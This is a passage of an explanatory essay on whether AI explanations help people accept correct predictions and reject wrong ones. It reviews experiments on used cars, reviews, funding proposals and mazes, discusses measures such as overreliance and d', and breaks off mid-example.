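# Why the benefit of AI explanations can depend on whether the model's prediction is correct or incorrect

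## How to measure whether an explanation helps

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) research develops ways to show people why an AI system gave a particular answer. A radiologist might see a coloured patch over the part of an X-ray that most influenced the system's diagnosis, and a chatbot user might get a paragraph of reasons with the reply. AI systems make mistakes, and in many settings a person still makes the final decision. Much of the hope behind XAI is that explanations will help this person accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones.

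An explanation can help people with one task, such as accepting correct predictions, while having no effect on the other, rejecting incorrect ones, or even making them worse at it. The obvious worry is that an explanation makes people more likely to follow the AI, which would help them when it is right and hurt them when it is wrong. Published experiments have found different effects, and comparing their results requires checking what the researchers counted.

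### A typical experiment

Researchers run an AI system on a set of cases with known answers, then split participants into three groups. The first group judges the cases alone. The second group, in the prediction-only condition, also sees the AI's prediction for each case (its answer, label or recommendation) but no explanation. The third group sees the same predictions with explanations. The effect of the explanations is the difference in accuracy between the third group and the second. Researchers need the first group to tell whether the AI helped at all, and whether person and AI reached complementary performance, which means that the two together were more accurate than either alone.

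In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on used cars. Each of the 240 participants saw 16 listings with photographs, technical specifications and an asking price, and judged whether the price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had decided the correct answers beforehand. GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, produced the predictions and short written explanations, and half of the participants saw the explanations. Separately, the researchers varied whether people saw only the AI's overall verdict or also its conclusions from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. No group worked without AI, so the experiment can measure the effect of the explanations but not how much the AI itself helped.

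They also picked the listings so that the AI was right in 75% of trials. Experimenters can largely choose this figure. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, for example, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) set it at 50% for a question-answering study. The choice can determine whether an explanation appears to help.

A feature-based explanation marks the words or attributes that most influenced the prediction. An example-based explanation shows similar cases with their answers. A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image or text by how much each contributed to the prediction. Written reasons support the prediction in ordinary sentences. A contrastive explanation gives reasons for more than one possible answer. Many experiments also show participants a confidence score, which indicates how sure the system is but gives no reason for the prediction.

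### Four outcomes

On each case the AI is right or wrong, and the person accepts the prediction or rejects it.

| | Person accepts the prediction | Person rejects the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Agreement with a correct prediction: the final answer is right | Underreliance: the final answer is wrong |
| AI is wrong | Overreliance: the final answer is wrong | Error recovery if the person then gives the right answer; otherwise the final answer is still wrong |

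*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on the same grid for tasks with two options. In these tasks, error recovery (the bottom right cell) is 100% minus overreliance. If a price is either reasonable or too high, for example, a person who rejects the wrong verdict has given the right one.

When a question has more than two possible answers, overreliance can fall much more than error recovery rises. In an invented quiz with four options per question, people follow 60% of the AI's wrong predictions. An explanation makes them suspicious and lowers that figure to 30%, but it doesn't point to the correct option, so everyone who rejects the AI's answer guesses among the other three. Error recovery, the share of these cases that people get right, then rises from about 13% to about 23%. Overreliance has halved, but people still get more than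 three quarters of these cases wrong. Reporting only overreliance would make the explanation look far more useful than it is. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found that researchers had mostly developed their measures on classification tasks where the person accepts or rejects a single piece of advice. Those measures fit poorly when the answer is open-ended.

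### Accuracy and the break-even point

Write p for the AI's accuracy, a for agreement with correct predictions (as a share of the cases where the AI is right) and r for error recovery (as a share of the cases where it is wrong). The person's final accuracy is

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r

Now let an explanation raise a by some gain g and lower r by some loss l. Accuracy changes by p·g − (1 − p)·l. Setting that to zero and solving for p gives the AI accuracy at which the gain exactly offsets the loss:

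break-even p = l / (g + l)

If an explanation makes people more accurate when the AI is correct and less accurate when it is incorrect, its overall effect depends on how often the AI is correct. The explanation raises people's overall accuracy when the AI's accuracy is above a break-even point and lowers it when the AI's accuracy is below that point. If the gain from explaining correct predictions equals the loss from explaining incorrect ones, the break-even point is 50%. If the loss is twice the gain, it is about 67%.

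The used-car experiment shows how much an accuracy figure can hide. Written explanations moved agreement with correct predictions from 69.9% to 74.6% and error recovery from 40.0% to 37.7%. Showing the separate verdicts on photographs and specifications moved agreement by almost the same amount, from 69.8% to 74.7%, but cut error recovery from 41.9% to 35.8%. Because the AI was right three times out of four, both changes raised accuracy, by about 2.9 and 2.2 percentage points. The formula puts their break-even points far apart, at roughly 33% for the written explanations and 55% for the separate verdicts. If people had behaved in the same way with an AI that was right half the time, the separate verdicts would have made them less accurate. (That "if" is doing some work. People who notice that an AI is often wrong may well stop treating it the same way.)

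The 33% deserves little weight, though, because only a quarter of the trials had a wrong prediction. That is about four per participant, so estimates of error recovery are much noisier than estimates of agreement. Mishra and colleagues could not distinguish the fall of 2.3 points from no change. By a rough conversion, their confidence interval runs from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 4, and an 8-point loss would put the break-even point above 60%. Most experiments with a reasonably accurate AI have similarly noisy estimates for wrong predictions, where it is most important to know what explanations do.

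### Acceptance threshold and discrimination

An explanation can improve decisions merely by making people follow the AI more, which is Schoeffer and colleagues' main argument against judging explanations by accuracy alone. Suppose a person cannot tell right predictions from wrong ones and accepts a fixed share of them. In a two-option task with an AI that is right 75% of the time, raising that share by ten percentage points raises accuracy by five points. Schoeffer and colleagues are equally wary of counting only how often people follow the AI. Suppose the AI is right on seven of ten cases and a person follows seven of its recommendations. Accuracy is 100% if those seven are the correct ones, but 40% if the three rejected recommendations are all correct.

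Measuring whether an explanation helps means separating a person's acceptance threshold, which is how readily they accept predictions in general, from their discrimination, which is how well they tell right predictions from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people pick out a signal from noise, gives a standard way to do this. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who have to spot inaccurate or unfair outputs. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used it to model how people take advice from an AI.

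The picture is as follows. Every prediction strikes the person as more or less plausible. Right predictions tend to seem more plausible than wrong ones, but the two bell curves overlap. The person accepts whatever lies above some cut-off. Moving the cut-off changes acceptance of right and wrong predictions together, while discrimination is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

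d' = z(acceptance when right) − z(acceptance when wrong)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d' of zero means the person accepts right and wrong predictions equally often. The calculation assumes, mainly for convenience, that both curves have the same width.

An invented example with two options shows why it helps to measure acceptance separately for correct and incorrect predictions. Without an explanation, people accept 80% of correct predictions and 60% of incorrect ones. With an explanation, they accept 88% of correct predictions and 72% of incorrect ones.

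| | Prediction only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance when the AI is right | 80% | 88% |
| Acceptance when the AI is wrong | 60% | 72% |
| Error recovery | 40% | 28% |
| Discrimination (d') | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | 72% | 76% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | 60% | 58% |

The explanation lowered participants' threshold for accepting the AI's predictions without making them better at recognising errors. Acceptance rose by 8 points when the AI was right and by 12 points when it was wrong, so the explanation improves decisions overall only if the AI is right more than 60% of the time. Two research teams could run this experiment with the same explanation and equally able participants and publish opposite conclusions, because one used an AI that was right 80% of the time and the other used one that was right 50% of the time.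 Subtracting the raw percentages would also be misleading. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong predictions shrinks from 20 points to 16, which looks like worse discrimination but comes only from both rates moving up towards 100%.

In the used-car experiment, the pooled rates give a d' of about 0.27 without written explanations and 0.35 with them, both low. The relevant test is whether explanations changed acceptance by different amounts for correct and incorrect predictions, and Mishra and colleagues found no detectable difference (p = .40). The change in acceptance was statistically significant only for correct predictions, but they warn against reading this as better discrimination. I think readers of this literature need the same warning, because a significant effect beside a non-significant one does not establish that the two differ.

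A threshold can also move the other way. *Beyond Recommender*, an exploratory study from 2024, compared an AI that recommends an answer with one that plays devil's advocate. It reports less overreliance and more underreliance with the devil's advocate, as one would expect if people had mainly become harder to convince. In the study by Pafla and colleagues, participants who trusted the AI less tended to score better. The researchers point out that distrust helps when an AI is wrong half the time.

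A looser threshold for accepting advice can help. In Berger and colleagues' model, people do better by accepting more advice when the AI is more accurate than they are, but doing so can hurt them when they are more accurate. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideally rational decision-maker facing the same task. It separates what people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely from what they lose by failing to tell when to follow it. An explanation that reduces the first loss is useful, but a simple instruction to trust the AI more might have done the same.

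### Ceiling effects

If people in the prediction-only condition already accept 97% of correct predictions and 60% of incorrect ones, an explanation can raise acceptance of correct predictions by at most 3 points but can lower acceptance of incorrect ones by up to 60. An experiment like this will find a benefit when the AI is wrong or hardly any benefit at all, even though the same explanation might have helped more hesitant people accept correct predictions. If people instead catch nearly every error without an explanation, any sizable benefit will appear when the AI is right. A finding that explanations help only when the AI is wrong can therefore result from how people performed without them, so the prediction-only results are the first thing to check in any such study.

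Researchers can choose tasks and participants that leave room for an explanation to help. Mishra and colleagues excluded professional car dealers and appraisers for this reason. Participants who saw only the overall verdict accepted 67.8% of correct predictions, so there was plenty of room for explanations to increase acceptance.

Discrimination scores reduce the problem but don't remove it. On the z scale, a move from 97% to 99% is about as large as a move from 60% to 76%, so d' can show an improvement that looks trivial in percentage points. But z(100%) is infinite, so d' can't be calculated for a participant who accepts every correct prediction unless the researcher adjusts the counts. A common adjustment adds half a case to the number accepted and one case to the total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used it when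 measuring with d' how well people told AI teammates from human ones. With this adjustment, accepting 12 out of 12 correct predictions scores as 96% and accepting 30 out of 30 scores as 98%, so near the ceiling d' partly depends on how many cases the experiment included.

### Comparing answers before and after advice

Agreement with an AI is weak evidence of reliance on it. A buyer who would have called the price reasonable anyway may agree with the AI without relying on it. To measure the AI's influence, many researchers ask people for an initial answer, show them the AI's prediction (with or without an explanation), and then ask for a final answer. They can then use the changes in people's answers to measure appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and rejecting its prediction when it is wrong.

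Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, set out the two most common measures, which Schemmer and colleagues had proposed the year before:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, the share in which the person switches to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, the share in which the person keeps the original answer.

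Higher scores are better on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. An explanation that only makes people readier to accept the AI's advice should raise the first and lower the second, while one that helps them tell correct advice from wrong advice should raise at least one without lowering the other. Casolin and colleagues tested feature-based explanations, example-based explanations and the two combined in an experiment with 274 participants, and found no benefit on either measure compared with predictions alone. Participants relied more on wrong advice when the explanations contained examples.

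Both measures leave out every case where the person's first answer matches the AI's because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, reliance cannot be inferred when the two agree from the start. So if the person and the AI make the same mistake, and the person corrects it after the explanation exposes it, relative self-reliance does not count the correction, although the simpler measure of error recovery does.

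Leaving out the cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start also changes the results substantially. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets in which people received AI predictions without explanations. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they rejected its answer 80% of the time. These figures make people look reluctant to change their answers. But the person and the AI agreed from the start in about two thirds of cases. With those cases included, people ended up with the AI's answer on about 80% of its right predictions and about half of its wrong ones. Both sets of figures are accurate, but a reader who compares a 34% adoption rate from a paper that excludes agreed cases with an 80% rate from one that includes them will wrongly think the results conflict.

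Papers define "over-reliance" differently, which makes their results harder to compare. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses the term for switching to a wrong prediction after initially disagreeing with it, whereas many papers use it for any acceptance of a wrong prediction. Among the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported over-reliance, 8 under-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance and 9 relative self-reliance. Twenty of the studies asked participants for an answer before showing them the AI's advice.

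Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's prediction has drawbacks too. They may anchor on that answer, and Schoeffer and colleagues add that in much real work nobody records an independent judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation. People who have already worked through a case also have their own answer to check the explanation against, which people who see the case, prediction and explanation all at once may not have.

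## Reviews and proposals, where explanations raised agreement either way

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) reported that explanations made people more likely to follow an AI whether it was right or wrong. Much of this debate starts from that result. They had released the work as a preprint in 2020, when most published experiments seemed to show that explanations helped.

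### An AI no more accurate than the person

Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI in those earlier experiments was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. The help improved people's decisions, but using the AI alone would have been better still. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, any explanation that gets them to copy it more often will seem helpful.

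Bansal and colleagues therefore measured how well people did alone and then picked cases on which the AI did about as well. Someone who always copied the AI would gain nothing over working alone, and the person and the AI could each correct mistakes the other made.

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Law-school questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Possible answers per case | 2 | 2 | 4 |
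| Accuracy of people alone (pilot tests) | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| Accuracy of the AI | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Cases the AI got wrong | 8 | 8 | 7 |

In the two review tasks, participants decided whether a review was mostly positive or mostly negative. The law-school questions were logical reasoning problems from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, made the predictions. The researchers recruited 1,626 crowd workers and, after screening, had around 100 in each condition. Participants learned the right answer after every case. In the review tasks, they earned a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which they could not reach by always copying the AI because it was right only 84% of the time.

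One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's prediction with a confidence score. This second group was the baseline for judging the explanations, and it is a more demanding baseline than a prediction without a score, because a low score already tells people which predictions to doubt. The other groups saw the prediction, the score and one of three kinds of explanation:

- **The top answer.** The interface highlighted the words in the review that counted most towards the predicted label. For a law-school question it showed a sentence or two in favour of the AI's answer.
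- **The top two answers.** This is a contrastive explanation. The interface also highlighted, in a second colour, the words that pointed to the opposite label, or showed an argument for the AI's second choice.
- **Adaptive.** Participants saw an explanation of the top answer alone when the AI's confidence was high, and of both answers when it was low.

No automatic method could produce usable arguments for the law-school questions, so one of the researchers condensed the preparation book's explanations of the correct answers and wrote arguments for the wrong options to match their tone and length. Participants therefore could not spot a wrong prediction by a clumsy argument and had to find the flaw in the logic. Another team later reused these texts in an experiment that the section on visual puzzles and law-school questions describes. In the review tasks, one more group saw adaptive explanations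 with phrases that a researcher had picked by hand, to test whether better highlights would help.

### Similar accuracy, with opposite changes underneath

Every group that worked with the AI was more accurate on average than either people or the AI alone, so complementary performance was possible on all three tasks. But no kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy on any task compared with showing only predictions and confidence scores, and the hand-picked phrases did no better than the automatic ones. On beer reviews in the main experiment, people alone scored 82%, people with predictions and confidence scores 89%, and people who also saw an explanation of the top answer 88% (p = .24 for the difference between the last two).

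Averaging the results hid a difference between cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. People who saw an explanation of its top answer were more accurate than people who saw only the confidence score when the AI was right, but less accurate on beer reviews and law-school questions when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues had found the same pattern in a pilot study with 150 people and a simpler model. They connect this pattern to older psychological research in which people who heard another person's explanation came to agree with it even when it was wrong.

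When an AI is right on 42 out of 50 reviews, the two changes can cancel only if the loss is much bigger than the gain. A gain of 2 points on the right predictions makes up for a loss of about 10 points on the wrong ones. Changes this lopsided can occur even if explanations don't make people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people accept 95% of right predictions and 40% of wrong ones, and that an explanation raises these rates to 97% and 50%. Accuracy is 89% before and after, and d', the measure of discrimination from the previous section, stays at about 1.9, so only the acceptance threshold has moved.

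The results on beer reviews and law-school questions are good evidence that explanations lowered people's threshold for accepting predictions. It is unclear whether explanations also made people worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. Bansal and colleagues ran significance tests on overall accuracy but reported the separate results for correct and incorrect predictions without comparable tests. Every participant in a task also judged the same cases, so the harm on beer reviews was measured on only eight reviews that the model got wrong. More participants would make the estimate for those eight more precise but wouldn't show whether the same harm would occur with other mistakes.

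Book reviews were an exception, where people who saw the top answer explained did about 5% better than the confidence-score group when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's errors were easy to see in this task, since most people working alone correctly judged the reviews it got wrong, and that participants learned to distrust the AI after seeing it make mistakes. In a sample of written comments, 30% of those on book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% on beer reviews and 11% on the law-school questions. One participant stopped relying on the AI's advice after two wrong answers.

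This is a better account of why explanations did little harm on book reviews than of why they helped, since the confidence-score group saw the same obvious mistakes and had the same reason to become suspicious. The highlights may also have revealed some errors. A few participants said they had become cautious because the AI sometimes focused on the wrong parts of a text. If so, a highlight helps when the reader can quickly see that it is irrelevant. Of the comments on the review tasks, 17% described using explanations to check the AI's decisions, compared with 2% of those on the law-school questions, where checking an argument takes far more work.

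### Explaining two answers instead of one

In the pilot study, people who saw explanations for both answers did better than people who saw an explanation for only one when the AI was wrong, but not when it was right. The second explanation apparently made people harder to convince, which again looks more like a higher threshold for agreeing with the AI than better judgment. In the main experiment, the overall difference between explaining one answer and explaining two was not significant on any task.

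Adaptive explanations were meant to combine the benefits of both approaches. The researchers split the 50 reviews in each task at the AI's median confidence. Of the 25 low-confidence predictions, 7 were wrong, compared with 1 of the 25 high-confidence ones. If people become more sceptical of the first group and more trusting of the second, they should get better at telling right predictions from wrong ones across the whole set. On all three tasks, people did agree less with low-confidence predictions when they saw both answers explained, as intended. On beer reviews, adaptive explanations also did better than explaining only the top answer when the AI was wrong, and better than always explaining two answers when it was right. The effects were smaller on the other tasks, and final accuracy was not significantly higher than the confidence-score group's on any task.

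One likely reason is that the confidence-score group already had the information that determined which explanation appeared. About a quarter of the 90 participants who mentioned the score in their comments said they distrusted the AI below a personal cut-off, usually between 80% and 100%. Bansal and colleagues add that people who doubt a prediction must still find the right answer themselves, which on the law-school questions meant choosing among three other options.

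All of these results come from people who saw the case, the prediction and the explanation together. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that highlights in a review's text make it almost impossible to read the review independently. The law-school questions partly address this problem, because the interface showed the AI's answer in a separate pane and more participants said they had worked out their own answer first than in the review tasks. Explanations still lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. This is consistent with arguments being hard to check, but the two kinds of task differ in too many ways to isolate a cause.

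### Written reasons, from neutral to propaganda

Highlighted words explain little, but a large language model can write several fluent paragraphs in support of any prediction, in any tone. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) tested with 320 people whether more persuasive explanations mislead people more, as one might reasonably expect. Participants read a short table of facts about a person and judged either whether an adult earned more than $108,000 a year or whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. OpenAI's GPT-4o made the predictions and was right for roughly 72–76% of the adults and 67–69% of the students.

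A quarter of the participants saw predictions alone. The rest also saw an explanation from GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked to write neutrally, persuasively, or in the style of propaganda with logical fallacies. One propaganda-style explanation described a 28-year-old manager as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". The three versions were similar in length, and the researchers used only cases where GPT-4o made the same prediction in all three. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned the right answer after each one.

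Marusich and colleagues preregistered the hypotheses that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance on the AI and reduce accuracy. The results supported neither. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the four conditions (p = .44). Reliance, the share of predictions that people followed, was highest with the neutral and persuasive explanations, but only the neutral ones differed significantly from predictions alone (p = .03). Reliance was lower with the propaganda-style explanations, possibly because people found them unconvincing. Neutral explanations were enough to raise agreement, and more persuasive wording did not raise it further.

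The researchers then looked at right and wrong predictions separately in an exploratory analysis. People in every condition followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. But in the explanation conditions, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases more. Marusich and colleagues interpret this as reduced discernment, which they suggest may explain why relying more on a fairly accurate AI did not improve accuracy.

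The first half of that interpretation is doubtful. Marusich and colleagues compare raw percentages on a graph, without a significance test, and agreement can rise more for wrong predictions even when discrimination is unchanged, as in the invented example in the previous section. They show fairly well that the acceptance threshold fell. Discrimination may also have weakened, but establishing that would require comparing d' between conditions, and each participant saw only about six wrong predictions.

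A uniform rise in agreement could also explain the unchanged accuracy. If people follow both right and wrong predictions 5 percentage points more often, and the AI is right 70% of the time, their accuracy rises by 2 points. An experiment with 80 people per condition could easily miss a gain that small.

In an exploratory analysis, people who read the propaganda-style explanations took much longer to answer. Timing began after the full text had appeared, but the text appeared at an average of about 16 words a second, faster than almost anyone reads, so the measured time included some reading. The neutral explanations were about as long, so length alone can't account for the difference. People may have spent the extra time working out what to make of such odd prose. In another exploratory analysis, fewer people beat the AI's own accuracy with the two persuasive styles (23% and 24%) than with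 neutral explanations (31%) or predictions alone (30%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

Three of the same researchers worked on a 2021 study that found that explanations of a conventional classifier's predictions did not improve accuracy over the predictions alone. The newer experiment extends that finding to fluent prose. GPT-4o was already an old model when the results came out, so the team regenerated the explanations with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found a broadly similar pattern across the three styles. They do not expect newer models to change the outcome much, though they have not tested this on people.

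### Advice to reject a proposal

Many organisations would like to use AI for judgments that, unlike incomes or exam results, are not matters of record, such as which proposals deserve a closer look. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a 2024 working paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes a field experiment with MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds ventures with a social purpose. MIT Solve had received 531 entries to a competition on health equity. The researchers drew 48 at random and had 228 evaluators decide which should go on to the next round. Seventy-two of the evaluators were MIT Solve staff, judges or affiliates, and 156 were students or recent graduates. They made 3,002 decisions in all.

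GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, recommended passing or rejecting each proposal on five criteria. Evaluators worked without AI, with the recommendations alone, or with the recommendations and a written rationale of around 200 words per criterion. Each evaluator worked in two of these three conditions, with a countdown of two and a half minutes per proposal. The working paper reports how often their decisions matched GPT-4's:

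| GPT-4's recommendation | Evaluators without AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 38% | about 60% | 65% |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |

Most of the influence came from the recommendation itself. Seeing that GPT-4 would reject a proposal raised agreement by about 22 points, and the rationale added roughly 5 more. For recommendations to pass, the rationale added nothing. The organisers wanted to screen out more than half of the entries, so the researchers set a strict cut-off for GPT-4, which rejected 28 of the 48. On their own, evaluators would have passed most of those 28, so there was a lot of disagreement that a rationale could reduce.

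The rationales mattered mainly for subjective criteria. MIT Solve's staff treat three criteria as factual: whether a prototype exists, whether the proposal addresses the competition's question and whether it uses technology. They treat the other two as subjective, namely whether the application is complete and intelligible and whether its quality justifies a reviewer's time. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on factual grounds, the rationale made no detectable difference. When it rejected one on subjective grounds, evaluators who saw the rationale followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only the recommendation. Lane and colleagues found this among both experts and non-experts.

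Following the AI more often is harmful only if the AI is wrong, and later versions of the paper address this. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that rationales raised compliance but did not improve the quality of decisions over recommendations alone, and that they may have led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential. A newer version, quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, an article in the trade magazine iStart, states more firmly that the rationales led people to follow the AI's recommendations to reject disproportionately, "substantially increasing false negatives", which are proposals that the evaluators rejected and an expert panel would have advanced. Wright gives no figure for the increase. The two versions also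 differ on how rationales compare with no AI. In the 2025 version, evaluators in both AI conditions did better than evaluators working alone. In the version Wright quotes, only the recommendations without explanations improved decisions.

"Wrong" has a weaker meaning here than in the other two experiments, because it means only that a panel disagreed. The panel had four members, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the newer version by the technology company Okoone. Nobody knows which of the 48 ventures would have succeeded. The rationales had their largest effect on the subjective criteria, where a panel's opinion is least reliable as a standard. An evaluator who changed their mind after reading GPT-4's reasons and rejected a proposal the panel liked may have made a mistake, or may have noticed a weakness the panel overlooked. The shift in behaviour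 is well established, but the claim that it made decisions worse depends on how much one trusts the panel.

The rationales made evaluators more likely to agree only when the AI recommended rejection; agreement with recommendations to pass stayed at 88%. Okoone adds that evaluators passed fewer of the proposals that the panel would have rejected. This decrease, along with the increase in wrongly rejected proposals, would be expected if evaluators had simply become stricter. Determining whether they also became worse at distinguishing proposals the panel would pass from those it would reject requires comparing how much the rationales raised agreement with correct and incorrect recommendations to reject, as judged by the panel. The increase in wrongly rejected proposals covers only the incorrect ones.

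One result in the 2024 working paper seems to suggest the opposite. Lane and colleagues found from records of mouse activity that evaluators who clicked more while looking at a proposal were more likely to override GPT-4 when it rejected on factual grounds, especially if they had a rationale to read. *The Future of Decision-Making*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the working paper, presents this as a sign of a new skill, "AI interaction expertise". The abstract of the 2025 version does not mention the result. The 2026 text that Wright quotes emphasizes instead that "narratives suppress productive overrides by substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Both could be true, since rationales might reduce correct overrides on average while the most active evaluators still overrode more than the rest. But the researchers did not assign people to click more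 or less, and someone who already disagrees with a rejection may click around looking for grounds to overturn it. Nor does the effort behind an override make it correct. The finding is therefore weak evidence that reading explanations more closely protects people from an AI's mistakes.

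## Mazes, where an explanation can be cheap to check

Checking an argument for one answer to a law-school question takes nearly as much thought as answering the question. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that this was why explanations had often failed to protect people from an AI's mistakes. They ran five studies with mazes, which they could make much harder while keeping the explanations easy to check. In the hardest mazes, explanations cut overreliance sharply.

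### The maze task

Participants saw a maze with a starting point and four exits, and had to find the exit that a person could reach. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and the researchers could choose which mazes it got wrong. Like Bansal and colleagues, they set the AI's accuracy close to that of people working alone, choosing 80% because people in pilot tests had solved 83.5% of the mazes. With four exits, someone guessing at random would match a wrong prediction only a quarter of the time.

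Small mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and large ones 50 by 50. Six people tried the mazes beforehand without AI. The researchers kept a small maze only if all six solved it, and a medium or large maze only if at least one of them got it wrong.

The main explanation was a highlighted path on the maze, showing the AI's route from the start to the suggested exit. A written explanation gave the same route beside the maze, one word per step ("left, up, right"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so both explanations contained everything a person needed to catch the mistake. The highlighted path was much easier to check, because a person could follow the coloured line with their eyes and look for a wall. To check the written version, they had to keep their place in a long list of directions and in the maze at the same time.

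Participants practised alone and then with the AI, and learned after each practice maze whether their answer was correct. During the test they got no feedback, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was. Those with small or medium mazes judged 30, of which the AI got six wrong. Those with large mazes judged 15, so each saw only about three wrong predictions. In pilot studies, small changes to the interface, such as adding a progress bar or giving the AI a name, had altered the results. The researchers used the plainest version, but their numbers may not apply to other interfaces.

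### Highlighted paths in small, medium and large mazes

The first study had 340 participants, half with predictions only and half with highlighted paths as well. Vasconcelos and colleagues show overreliance in bar charts and model estimates without listing the percentages. An earlier workshop paper on the same study, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *When Do XAI Methods Work?*, gives model coefficients that imply roughly the following rates for a typical participant and maze:

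| | Prediction only | With highlighted path |
|---|---|---|
| Small mazes | under 1% | under 1% |
| Medium mazes | 20% | 9% |
| Large mazes | 67% | 27% |

These are conversions, and the raw percentages were probably less extreme. (They also assume that where the workshop paper's appendix contrasts "easy" with "hard" mazes, it means small and medium ones, which fits the other estimates.)

In large mazes, the highlighted path cut the odds of following a wrong prediction by a factor of about 5.7 (95% interval 2.4 to 16). In small mazes it made no detectable difference, as the researchers had predicted. They reason that a highlighted path saves hardly any effort when the maze is easy to solve. They may be right, but people followed almost no wrong predictions in small mazes even without an explanation, which left little room for a reduction. This is a floor effect, the counterpart of the ceiling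 problem described in the section on measurement.

Highlighted paths may also have helped in medium mazes, though the usual summary is that they helped only in hard ones. The researchers had predicted that highlighting would reduce the odds of following a wrong prediction in medium mazes, and they did not find a reliable reduction. But the best estimate is that the odds fell by a factor of 2.5, with an interval from a slight increase to an eightfold drop. The researchers also did not test directly whether the effect was larger in large mazes than in medium ones. The results are as consistent with an effect that grows steadily with difficulty as with one that appears only in the largest mazes.

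### Written directions, marked errors and bonuses

For the second study, the researchers recruited 170 more people, gave them written directions, and compared them with the people who had seen highlighted paths. The odds of overreliance were about five times as high with written directions in both medium and large mazes. In an exploratory analysis, written directions did no better than predictions alone at any difficulty.

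This comparison is the best evidence in the paper that the effort needed to check an explanation matters, because the mazes and routes were the same and only the format differed. But the researchers recruited the written-directions group later instead of randomly assigning people to formats, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The third study made errors even easier to see. In one version the highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall, and in another it turned blue from that point on. None of the 15 people who saw the blue paths followed a wrong prediction, but they made only about 45 decisions, and a true rate of 5% or so could easily produce no cases in a sample that small. The version in which the path stopped had 16 participants and was clearly better than predictions alone, but not clearly better than the ordinary highlighted path.

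Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people are unlikely to agree with an AI when they know it is wrong. This finding is of limited use to someone designing a real system, because software that can detect where a route crosses a wall can also discard the route and look for another. The blue line is closer to an error alarm than to an explanation, and most AI systems have no such alarm because they cannot detect which of their answers are wrong.

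In the fourth study, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The larger bonus cut the odds of following a wrong prediction by a factor of about 2.5. Highlighted paths again reduced overreliance compared with predictions alone, by more than in the first study. People evidently have some control over how often they follow an AI's mistakes, since higher pay wouldn't help if they couldn't notice the mistakes.

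### Weighing effort against payoff

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this with a cost-benefit account borrowed from behavioural economics. A person given an AI's prediction can solve the task alone, check the prediction, or accept it unchecked. Solving and checking take effort but make a right answer more likely. Accepting takes no effort, but the AI may be wrong. People weigh these options, mostly unconsciously, and choose whichever seems most worthwhile. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easy enough that people choose it over accepting.

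In an invented example, a right answer is worth 20 points and the AI is right 80% of the time, so accepting its answer without checking earns 16 points on average. Solving a small maze takes 2 points' worth of effort and solving a large one takes 10, and anyone who makes the effort gets it right. Checking the AI's answer by tracing a highlighted path takes 1 point. Checking it by following written directions takes 3 points in a small maze and 8 in a large one. A person who checks finds a mistake 20% of the time and then has to solve the maze as well. Tracing the path in a large maze is therefore worth 20 − 1 − (0.2 × 10) = 17 points on average.

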